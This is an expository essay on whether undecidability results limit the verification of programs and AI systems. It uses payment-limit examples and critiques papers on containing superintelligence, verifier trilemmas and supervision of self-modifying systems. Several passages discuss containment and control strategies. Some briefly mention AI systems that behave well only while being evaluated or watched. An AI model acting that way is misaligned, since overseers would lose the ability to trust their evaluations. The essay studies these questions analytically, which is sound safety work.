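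A contrary opponent doesn't create a paradox either. Suppose the supplier's program searches for a proof that FairBot will cooperate, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. If T proved that this program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and T could prove that too. The supplier's program would then find that proof and defect, so T would have proved something false. Therefore, if T proves only truths, FairBot finds no proof and defects. The supplier's program finds no proof either, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

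FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste of $1. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof in a stronger system, T plus the axiom that T is consistent. T alone can't prove that FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, because that would require proving that T contains no false proof that this program cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against a program that always cooperates, and can't be exploited if its proof systems are sound.

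FairBots still cooperate when they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems, because the argument depends on what the code does, not how it is written. Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by submitting a different program. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate, so no opponent can get more than $2 from it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof to derive cooperation between programs.

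### Limited searches and readable code

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot can limit itself to proofs up to a certain length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, develops a bounded version of Löb's theorem for such agents. Suppose a FairBot limited to proofs of at most *k* symbols plays against a copy of itself. If the claim that they cooperate has a proof within that limit, both copies find it and cooperate, so the claim is true. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists once *k* is large enough, so the two programs cooperate.

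The theorem provides one general argument for all large *k*, so such a proof does not have to follow both searches step by step, which would make it far longer than *k*. Applying the argument to a particular limit mostly means writing down the number, which takes about as many symbols as *k* has digits. The search still takes a great deal of computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are often far from efficient.

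Circular reference therefore need not prevent verification. Each FairBot's action depends on what it can prove about the other's, yet an auditor can read both programs, follow the proof and know that they will cooperate before either one runs. The auditor and the programs all need reliable access to the code that will actually run, and that code has to be simple enough for a proof to exist within the limit. If a supplier's program would cooperate but its code is too complex for FairBot to prove this, FairBot defects, so the supplier has a financial reason to write code that others can verify.

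## What does Rice's theorem rule out?

FairBot decides whether to cooperate by proving something about its opponent's code. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* asks how this kind of reasoning can work, since Rice's theorem makes every interesting property of an arbitrary program's behavior undecidable. The replies point out that the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but doesn't prevent proofs about a specific one.

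### The theorem and its proof

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers every semantic property that at least one program has and at least one lacks. For any such property, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary program, always finish, and correctly decide whether the program has the property. We can treat the amount a payment program pays as its output. A program that runs forever on an invoice gives no output, so it pays nothing.

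The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that anyone who could decide the property could also solve the halting problem. Suppose someone has written a verifier, `within_limit(program)`, that always finishes and correctly reports whether a program stays within $500 on every invoice. You want to know whether some other program, `mystery`, ever stops on an input `x`. You write this:

```
test(invoice):
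    simulate mystery on x until it stops
    send a payment of $501
```

CSER gives almost the same program, with a call to an unsafe function as its last line. If `mystery` stops, `test` pays $501 on every invoice, but if `mystery` runs forever, `test` never reaches its last line and pays nothing. So `test` stays within the limit exactly when `mystery` runs forever. If you give the code of `test` to `within_limit` without running it, you can work out from the answer whether `mystery` stops. Since no program can determine this for every `mystery` and every `x`, `within_limit` can't exist.

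The same construction works for every other property the theorem covers. A program that runs forever on every invoice has the $500 property, so the last line of `test` had to break the limit. That program lacks the property "pays every invoice of up to $500 from an approved supplier", so for this property we replace the last line with the original five-line payment program. `test` then has the property exactly when `mystery` stops. A suitable replacement always exists, because the theorem covers only properties that some programs have and others lack.

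### Why secrecy doesn't help

A contrapredictive agent has to learn the prediction to defy it, so Alice could predict Bob by not telling him her prediction. Keeping a verifier's output secret doesn't get around Rice's theorem, because `test` doesn't use that output. We could specify the whole collection of `test` programs, one for each `mystery` and `x`, before anyone designed a verifier, and any verifier designed later would still fail on some of them.

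The halting proof shows how to construct one such failure, using a program, `mystery`, that runs a copy of the verifier's method. The program runs this copy whether or not the auditor announces her verdict. If she also hid her method, an opponent would have more trouble finding the program, but it would still be in the collection.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem either. Alice could outlast Bob because he had to act within a million steps. `mystery` has no deadline, so an auditor who has watched it for a trillion steps may not know whether it will stop on the next one.

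### Deadlines and visible violations

A question about a program's behavior becomes decidable if it includes a deadline. To find out whether a program pays more than $500 on a given invoice within its first million steps, you run it for a million steps. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because this isn't a semantic property. Two programs can make the same payments at different speeds, so one can meet the deadline while the other misses it. The question is decidable even for all invoices at once, because a program can read at most a million symbols of an invoice in a million steps. That leaves finitely many cases, although far too many to try one by one.

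*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) shows that when a problem is undecidable, a search with a computable cutoff must miss infinitely many cases. So however we calculate a deadline from a program's code, infinitely many programs will break the limit only after their deadlines have passed.

The busy beaver function, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can take before halting when started on a blank tape. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gives BB(4) as 107. BB(5) is 47,176,870, and BB(6) has more than 36,000 digits. A five-state machine that is still running after 47,176,870 steps will therefore run forever. An algorithm that could calculate BB(*n*) for every *n* would solve the halting problem, because it would show how long to wait for any machine to halt.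 It follows that BB grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

Rice's theorem also doesn't stop an auditor from noticing a violation once it happens. If a program with a $500 limit pays $501, the record of its run up to that payment proves the violation, and anyone can check it. This works because the limit is a safety property. "Eventually pays every invoice from an approved supplier" isn't a safety property. If the program gets stuck on an invoice, the auditor sees only that it hasn't paid yet, and may never have enough evidence to be sure it won't.

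### Stricter rules and restricted languages

A computer can decide syntactic properties, and programmers often choose a syntactic rule strict enough to guarantee the behavior they want. One example is the rule that a limit check must come immediately before every instruction to pay. Type checkers in many programming languages work similarly. They reject a program that tries to add a number to a supplier's name, even if the faulty line would never run, so they don't have to determine whether it would.

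Some languages go further and guarantee a semantic property for every program they accept. One reply to the forum post mentions Coq (now called Rocq), whose checker accepts only programs that always halt, so the halting problem is trivial within that language.

A language with this guarantee can't express every program that always halts, provided a computer can list and run all the language's programs that take a number and return a number. The proof uses diagonalization again. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs the *n*th program on the list with input *n*, and adds 1 to the result. This program always halts, but it differs from every program on the list, so nobody can write it in that language.

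Guaranteeing that programs halt doesn't make their other properties decidable, either. Consider this variation on `test`:

```
slow_test(invoice):
    simulate mystery on x for as many steps as the invoice number
    if mystery has stopped, send a payment of $501
    stop
```

`slow_test` finishes on every invoice, but it stays within $500 on all of them exactly when `mystery` never stops. A method that could decide whether any given program like this stays within the limit would therefore still solve the halting problem. A company that wants to guarantee the limit has to build it into the language, for example by providing a single payment instruction that refuses amounts above $500.

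### Verifiers that can answer "don't know"

A verifier that may return "don't know" can also handle programs in an ordinary language, always finish, and never certify a bad program. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a systematic way to build such verifiers, in 1977. The verifier follows the program on a rough description that covers all invoices, rather than on one invoice at a time.

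In the five-line payment program, the verifier might record only the range the amount must fall in. At the start, the amount could be zero or more. After the line that stops invoices above $500, it is between $0 and $500. The payment line sends that amount, so the verifier certifies the program.

Now suppose the last line pays `amount - amount + 100`. The program always pays $100, but a verifier that tracks only ranges can't prove this. It treats each `amount` as any number between 0 and 500, so it calculates that the difference lies between −500 and 500. Adding 100 gives a range from −400 to 600, and the verifier returns "don't know". A better verifier would detect that both numbers come from the same variable.

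Programmers can keep making improvements like this, but every such verifier will fail to certify infinitely many programs that stay within the limit. If it missed only finitely many, programmers could add those as a list of exceptions and get a decision procedure, which Rice's theorem rules out.

### One program and the Riemann hypothesis

For a single program, one of the constant answers "yes" and "no" is always right, but proving which one can be extremely hard.

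The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Yedidia and Aaronson designed a Turing machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. Their machine doesn't need to calculate any zeros, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. For every *n* from 1 up,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(*n*) − *n*²/2)² < 36*n*³,

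where δ(*n*) is a whole number that depends on which numbers below *n* are primes or powers of primes. When *n* is 10, for example, the left side is in the hundreds and the right side is 36,000. The machine checks one *n* after another and halts if the inequality ever fails. We can turn it into a payment program:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if the inequality fails for n
        send a payment of $501
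        stop
```

The program is short, and anyone can follow its instructions. Yedidia and Aaronson's version had 5,372 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, a catalog of small machines whose behavior depends on hard mathematical problems, lists a version from Google DeepMind with 95 states.

Until November 2026, nobody could prove that the program would never pay. Running it couldn't prove this, because each successful check leaves infinitely many values of *n* untested. Then the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Since the inequality was already known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, the program is harmless if its code calculates the inequality correctly.

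The program was just as harmless before anyone had a proof. Rice's theorem didn't rule out a proof or imply that one existed. Similarly, James Randels described a machine in a 1965 dissertation that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. People learned that it never halts when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

CSER argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But nobody designed Antihydra, a six-state machine found by people studying small Turing machines, to be hard to predict. It starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about as randomly as heads and tails, the machine will almost certainly never halt, but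 BusyBeaverWiki lists the question as unsolved. Antihydra shows that a tiny program can be very hard to analyze. It doesn't refute CSER, because an open problem may still have a provable answer, and companies don't choose payment programs by trying every possible machine.

### A program that searches for contradictions

In some cases a given theory contains no proof at all. Suppose a company's verifier certifies programs by finding proofs in the set theory ZFC, and someone submits this program:

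```
for each possible proof in ZFC
    if it is a correct proof that 0 = 1
        send a payment of $501
        stop
```

If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the program never pays. Proving this in ZFC would amount to proving in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out, so the verifier will never certify the program, however long it searches.

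It might even conclude that the program will pay. A consistent theory can prove false statements, including that a search like this one eventually succeeds. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) explains in an appendix that ruling this out requires a stronger assumption than consistency. The company would then reject a harmless program, which is less serious than certifying a dangerous one.

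A stronger theory, such as Lean's logic, can prove this program harmless, but any consistent theory a verifier might use has a similar program that it cannot prove harmless. So unprovability, unlike undecidability, depends on which theory the verifier uses.

According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so proving that the Riemann program never pays required no new assumption. Before the proof appeared, nobody could tell from the program's code whether this was provable but hard, like Fermat's last theorem, or unprovable, as with the search for contradictions.

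A small program is enough to search for contradictions. Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC can't prove runs forever, assuming that ZFC is consistent. It looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that implies ZFC is consistent, rather than searching through proofs directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* reports that Vladimir Reshetnikov had reduced the size to 215 states by October 21, 2026, with a machine that searches for a proof of 0 = 1. Researchers have also proved the value of BB(5), which settles whether each five-state machine halts. The smallest machine whose halting ZFC can't settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states.

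### Rice's theorem for robots

Rice's original theorem is about programs that take an input and may eventually produce an output. A robot, however, is supposed to keep running, read its sensors repeatedly, and respond promptly each time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, point out that a version for robots doesn't follow directly from the original, so they prove one separately.

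In their model, a robot repeats a cycle of reading its sensors, carrying out a limited number of instructions, and acting or staying idle. Its behavior is the set of all infinite sequences of inputs and actions it can produce. The robot has a property, such as obeying traffic rules, if every such sequence satisfies that property.

Each cycle must finish quickly, so the robot can't stop to run `mystery` the way `test` does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen instead spread the simulation over many cycles. Suppose the property is "never drives faster than 5 miles per hour". We build a robot that stays idle and simulates a few steps of `mystery` in each cycle. If `mystery` ever stops, the robot starts driving at 20 miles per hour. It obeys the speed limit exactly when `mystery` runs forever, so no algorithm can decide from a robot's code whether it obeys the limit. For a property that an idle robot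 would violate, such as answering every alarm, we build a robot that behaves as required while the simulation runs and goes idle forever if `mystery` stops.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Some robots have the property and some lack it.
- Programmers can combine any robot's program with that of an idle robot, as in the two constructions above.
- The robot has a processor as powerful as a Turing machine, or can send the simulation to an outside computer that has one.
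- The property is "regular", which means that a violation still counts as a violation if the robot was idle for a while first. Similarly, if staying idle violates the property, it still does so after a period of activity.

Regularity is a reasonable assumption for most safety or legal rules. It excludes properties such as "stays idle for the first ten cycles", because a robot that moves immediately would satisfy this property if we added a ten-cycle delay at the start. An auditor can still decide this property, since ten short cycles with a finite set of sensor signals leave finitely many cases to check.

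The assumption about the processor is more restrictive, because no robot has a Turing machine's unlimited memory. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable when finite-state machines can describe both the robot's behavior and the property.

A second theorem covers a verifier that can read the robot's code, choose its inputs and watch it for a finite time before giving a verdict. The robot can follow the verifier's progress. It might stay idle during the test, then start speeding if the verdict is "yes" and stay idle forever if the verdict is "no". Either verdict is wrong, even if the verifier can do things that no algorithm can.

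This robot is a contrapredictive agent, so the second theorem, unlike the first, needs the revelation condition. The second theorem doesn't apply to an auditor who disconnects her equipment and keeps her verdict to herself, but the first still does if she relies on an algorithm to reach that verdict.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are meant to stop robots from acting unethically while they operate. This conclusion seems too strong. A governor can block any command to drive faster than 5 miles per hour without determining whether the robot would ever give one. It only needs a rule that a computer can check for each action. Such a rule is much harder to write for ethics than for a speed limit, but not because of Rice's theorem.

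## Do these theorems show that AI behavior cannot be verified?

Several papers use a theorem about all programs to draw a conclusion about the AI systems that people will build. This inference requires at least one further premise, which is usually the weakest part of the argument.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gave an early and careful version of the argument. Jilk describes an agent by its policy, which chooses the next action from the agent's full history of perceptions and actions. A standard of conduct is a set of acceptable histories, and an agent meets the standard if it never turns an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it meets a given standard, provided that the standard forbids something and always leaves an acceptable action available. Jilk adds that people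 may still be able to prove that a particular agent meets the standard. This is easy, for example, if the agent never acts.

### A program that runs any other program

Three months later, Alfonseca and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on containing a superintelligence. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, which may describe the whole state of the world. They then write a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and carries out a harmful procedure if T stops. This is the same trick as the `test` program that pays $501 when `mystery` stops. The argument runs as follows:

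1. HaltHarm harms humans on the input (T, I) exactly when T halts on I.
2. An algorithm that computed Harm for every program and input would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such algorithm.
3. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and its programming language contains an operation that harms humans.
4. So no algorithm can determine whether a superintelligence will do harm, and nobody can contain it.

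Steps 1 and 2 are correct. CSER replies that these steps concern arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, makes the same point in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs."

This reply isn't quite enough, because HaltHarm is a particular program, only two lines long, and still no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm. A superintelligence that ran whatever instructions it came across might be just as hard to predict. But an engineer deciding whether to deploy HaltHarm needs to know only whether it is safe on all inputs, not what it will do on each one. It isn't safe on all of them, since some Turing machines halt at once, so she can reject it and build something else.

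CSER's other reply is that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even this may give up more than necessary. HaltHarm is unpredictable in a dangerous way because its harmful action depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, and step 3 doesn't establish that a superintelligence would have to work like that. Consider this program:

```
read a program and an input
simulate the program on the input
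if it stops with a positive number, pay that amount or $500, whichever is smaller
stop
```

The program can simulate any Turing machine, and no algorithm can always tell whether it will pay. But it clearly never pays more than $500, as long as the simulated program can't make payments itself. Being able to run any program makes only some questions about a machine undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, but they think these classes are too narrow for a superintelligence. They expect it to be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, because people would want its help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER responds that the problems people care about aren't arbitrary either. A person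 with paper and pencil can carry out any program, but we don't usually call people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work out for a reason.

Computability theory doesn't settle this disagreement over whether any of the systems people can verify are useful. Alfonseca and colleagues may be right that few are. A programmer can easily cap payments in the last line of a program, but nobody knows how to write a similar cap on harm. CSER also accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

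Jilk explains why rules about harm are much harder to specify than rules about payments. A rule such as "never kill a human" needs a definition of killing. A list of methods would never be complete, and changing the rule to "never cause a human's death" would require a definition of "cause". To guarantee good outcomes, the designers would also need an accurate model of the physical world and the people in it. These problems would remain even with a perfect verifier, because the designers would still have to decide what it should verify.

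### What a control strategy has to allow

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise." Under this definition, a strategy fails if it ever blocks a harmless action, so a sealed box that lets nothing out wouldn't count as containment, even though it would protect everyone. The theorem therefore rules out a strategy that stops every harmful action and allows every harmless one, which is a much weaker claim than the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* suggests.

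Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, offers a more useful way to state the task. A gatekeeper decides which programs may run. Let P be the set of all programs that satisfy the rules, and O the programs in P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A of admitted programs such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, then O = P, and Alfonseca and colleagues' reduction shows that the task is impossible. If O contains only payment programs that follow a simple template, the gatekeeper can check for the template and reject everything else. Working systems already reject some safe programs to make verification possible. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which lets people run small extension programs inside the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe.

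The programs that a sound verifier misses needn't be ones that anybody wants. For any such verifier, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program that it will never certify:

```
search for a certificate that this program never pays more than $500
if one turns up, pay $501
```

If the verifier is sound, no certificate exists, so the search never ends and the program pays nothing. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier, and a company would lose nothing by rejecting it.

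Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions to see how often ordinary programs perform a forbidden operation. About 1.6 percent did. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30 percent of those that did, but watching 128 steps missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that adversarial programs, not typical ones, are the obstacle. The experiment only partly supports this, because it left out programs whose behavior the available methods couldn't determine, and those are the most likely to be difficult to verify. Random programs are also a poor guide to trained AI systems, which might learn to behave well while someone is watching.

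An auditor can confirm every violation of a payment limit once it happens, but some requirements are harder to check. Suppose a program learns one of two secret prices and must publish the same report in either case. An auditor runs it once with each price. One run publishes a line and the other publishes nothing. The silent run may be about to publish the same line, or may never publish it. Pérez-Acle proves that, if only the content of the reports matters and not their timing, no method can confirm every leak, and none can confirm every program that keeps the secret.

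In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and related results "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment." One example is the command "Disobey this order", which an AI can't obey without disobeying it. This shows that designers can't make an AI follow every sentence that looks like an order, but it doesn't rule out making an AI respect a spending limit. Haider defines complete control as predicting all of an AI's actions and ensuring its safety in every possible scenario, but still recommends formal verification as an approximation. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise allow that people might determine whether a machine is harmful with an arbitrarily small error rate. They note that we use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't launch a missile, though they doubt that the same confidence would be justified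 with a superintelligence.

### Does it help if the system always halts?

Melo and colleagues start from the same undecidability result and reach a constructive conclusion. They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Their argument is:

1. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge.
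2. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed size, one can run it on every possible input and apply the judge to each output.
3. Designers can also start with parts that provably satisfy the judge and combine them in ways that preserve this.
4. So designers should build alignment into the architecture and require every system to halt.

The check in step 2 is possible only in principle. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, so even 100 bits would give too many to try one by one. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. That is true only because they fix the size of the inputs. The `slow_test` program halts on every invoice, yet whether programs like it stay within $500 is undecidable, because there is no largest invoice number.

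Halting is also different from safety, as Melo and colleagues point out. A program can empty the company's account and then halt, and a program that controls a car's brakes could cause an accident by halting at the wrong moment. They suggest giving a system a small number of final states, perhaps 32, so that human specialists can examine each one carefully. This would help with the brakes but not with the account, which is already empty by the time the program reaches its final state.

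Their most practical proposal is to run the judge on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. They apply this only to models that halt, because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. This restriction is unnecessary for a payment limit, because if the model runs forever, no output reaches the payment system and the company pays nothing. Halting matters for requirements that something eventually happen, such as paying every valid invoice.

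Melo and colleagues describe two ways to make a system halt. One is a counter that cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. The other is to give it a utility function

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter works whatever the system is trying to do. The cost works only if the system really does maximize *U*, and whether an AI system pursues the objective its designers specified is the very question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

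### When do safe parts make a safe whole?

Step 3 depends on how the parts fit together. Two programs that always halt will also halt when run in sequence, but putting one of them in a loop can break the guarantee. Melo and colleagues give the example of a language model that always finishes its reply, inside an agent that keeps calling the model until a particular reply appears. The agent may run forever even though each call ends.

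Payment limits can fail in the same way. Two programs that each pay at most $500 per invoice can together pay $1,000 on the same invoice. To limit its total spending, the company could make both programs deduct each payment from a shared budget, but it would then need a proof about the budget as well as each program.

A safe part can even produce the answers that an unsafe system uses. Melo and colleagues describe a wrapper that translates a forbidden request into one that an aligned model will accept, lets the model answer, and translates the answer back. All the model's own outputs satisfy the judge. Jilk gives a simpler example, an agent with an inner component that announces whether the agent will do something good or bad. The designers can easily prove that this component always announces "good", but the rest of the agent determines what the agent does. So a proof about the parts establishes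 something about the whole only if it also covers how they are connected.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, adds speed to the two properties of a good verifier. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system's parameters, such as its square or cube. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable:

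1. For ordinary neural networks, sound and complete verification is NP-hard, so no tractable method exists if P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable.
2. A tractable verifier has time to examine only finitely many inputs.
3. An aligned system and a misaligned one can behave identically on all of those inputs. A sound verifier must then reject both, so it isn't complete.

P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers are easy to check. If it is true, step 1 alone establishes the trilemma for neural networks. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision can't run every program, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

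This result applies to verifiers that must work for every network. Agarwal shows that a verifier can have any two of the three properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponentially long. Faster methods that calculate bounds on a network's outputs are sound but sometimes inconclusive. An inconclusive result is acceptable to a company that can choose a different network.

Agarwal also classifies reward scores and safety benchmarks as complete and tractable, but they are complete only in that every system scoring above the pass mark passes. An aligned system might fail a badly designed benchmark, so a benchmark may be incomplete as well as unsound as a test of alignment.

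### A verifier that reads the parameter

Steps 2 and 3 are meant to be a separate obstacle that would remain even if P = NP. Agarwal illustrates them with a simple family of systems. Each system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if *x* > θ and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the inputs, that is, if θ ≤ 0.05.

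The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. Suppose a verifier tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Both systems output 1 every time. A sound verifier that relies on these outputs has to reject both, along with every other aligned system, since all of them give the same nine answers. More generally, *n* inputs always leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems falls in the middle of that gap, the verifier wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least half as wide as the gap.

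A verifier with white-box access can read θ and compare it with 0.05. It certifies 0.04, rejects 0.06, and is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's definitions allow this, because the verifier receives the system itself and its speed is measured against the size of the parameters. The proof of the second theorem counts only the inputs a verifier tries and assumes that it learns nothing in any other way, so the proof fails even for Agarwal's own example. The theorem covers a much broader class of neural networks. Its conclusion still holds for that class if P ≠ NP, but this follows from step 1, not from the number of inputs a verifier can try.

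Even a black-box verifier can do well here by trying the input 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. Otherwise, θ is at least 0.05 and the verifier rejects the system, which is a mistake only when θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's gap is much larger because the proof sets the boundary after the verifier has chosen its inputs, whereas a real auditor would know the specification before choosing inputs. Few real systems have a single input that reveals so much, but the example doesn't show that a verifier must miss a wide range of aligned systems.

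The argument that the second obstacle would remain even if P = NP has the same gap. Agarwal assumes that a sound, complete and tractable verifier exists, then concludes from the limited number of queries that it can't be complete. If the verifier is complete, it must get information from the network's parameters that the query count doesn't include.

Finite evidence can certify behavior on infinitely many inputs when the evidence includes the code. The proof about the five-line payment program covers every invoice, and Agarwal's introduction mentions a sorting algorithm that people trust because they can prove it correct for every list. Agarwal's experiment used a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A sound method called interval bound propagation used the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on the output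 over a whole region at once. It certified a region of infinitely many points, covering 49 percent of the square.

The method was inconclusive for regions covering 64 percent or more, and Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts. A simpler explanation is that the method's bounds are loose. A network of this kind divides the square into at most 529 pieces and is linear on each, so its lowest output occurs at a corner of one of them. Checking every corner would settle the question. Large networks have far too many pieces to check this way, but that is the difficulty in step 1.

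Steps 2 and 3 are much more convincing as an argument about black-box testing, which can miss a hidden rule about one untested supplier. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related result about systems that can recognize when they are being evaluated. Under certain assumptions about what the system can do and what the evaluator can observe, the evaluator can't tell from good behavior in a finite evaluation whether the system is aligned or complies only under evaluation.

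### Every possible finite machine

Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A more ambitious argument tries to close this escape route with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950:

1. If a machine has unlimited memory, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying its behavior.
2. If a machine is finite and fixed, an exhaustive search can determine whether it is safe.
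3. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every formal statement whether it is true in all finite structures.
4. So no algorithm can guarantee safety across all possible finite machines, and finite memory is no escape.

A finite structure is a finite collection of objects, with tables showing how they are related. A company's suppliers, with a table of which supplier owns which, form a finite structure. One can check a statement such as "every supplier that owns another is approved" by going through the tables. To find out whether a statement is true in every finite structure, one could try structures of every size. The search will find a counterexample if there is one, but otherwise it never ends.

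Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. If a Turing machine M halts, a finite table can record its complete run. One can therefore write a statement that means "this table is not a complete record of M halting." This statement is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that could decide all such statements would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

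A company needs to know whether its payment program is safe on its own server. Because the server is one finite machine, this question is decidable by the search in step 2, although the search may take far too long. If the company buys a different server, it can ask the question again. Step 3 doesn't rule out proofs that cover machines of every size, either. For example, the five-line program stays within $500 on any computer that executes it correctly, however much memory the computer has. Like Rice's theorem, step 3 rules out only a single algorithm that works for every statement.

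### Systems that rewrite themselves

A similar argument applies to systems that modify their own code. Suppose an update rule turns each version's code into the next version's. If the rule makes some safe programs unsafe, under certain conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update will change its safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "has the same safety status after the update". Proponents conclude that nobody can permanently certify a system as safe unless it has stopped changing what it computes.

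A program can sometimes be verified even if it keeps changing. Suppose the payment program adds one new supplier to its approved list every night. It then pays invoices it would have refused the day before, so what it computes keeps changing. But the line that checks the amount stays the same, and one short proof shows that every future version will stay within $500. The theorem rules out an algorithm that can judge every program a harmful rule might update, but it still allows a proof about a particular program and rule, and designers can choose a rule that makes such a proof easy.

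Proponents also argue that handing the job to another AI wouldn't help:

1. To verify a general AI system, a supervisor must be able to represent everything the system might do.
2. The supervisor must therefore be a general, self-modifying AI itself.
3. It then needs a supervisor of its own, which needs another, and so on without end.

They add that a weaker supervisor would see only part of the system's behavior, so the system could misbehave in the rest.

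A supervisor that rejects every change lacking a proof avoids both problems. The AI system has to find a proof that its new version meets the specification, and the supervisor only has to check the proof line by line. A proof checker can be a short program that always finishes and never modifies itself, however capable the AI system is. It doesn't need to represent everything the system might do, so step 1 is false for this kind of supervisor. It also doesn't rely on a sample of the system's behavior, because the proof is about the code. The supervisor can keep the old version running until it has checked the proof, so that no unchecked version acts.

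The chain of supervisors then ends with a small, fixed program that people can inspect directly. They still have to trust the hardware, the specification, and the program's axioms, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system can't prove its own soundness. The supervisor will also reject every improvement that the AI can't prove safe. If it rejected nearly all of them, the system would be safe but would hardly improve.

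*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares this kind of gate with one that uses a classifier to guess which changes are safe. If safe and unsafe changes look similar, a classifier can accept fewer unsafe changes only by rejecting more safe ones. Scrivens measures each gate's usefulness by adding up its probability of accepting a safe change at every step. In Scrivens's model, over a million steps, a classifier that is allowed to accept an expected total of one unsafe change scores at most about 87. A verifier that accepts half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones scores about 500,000.

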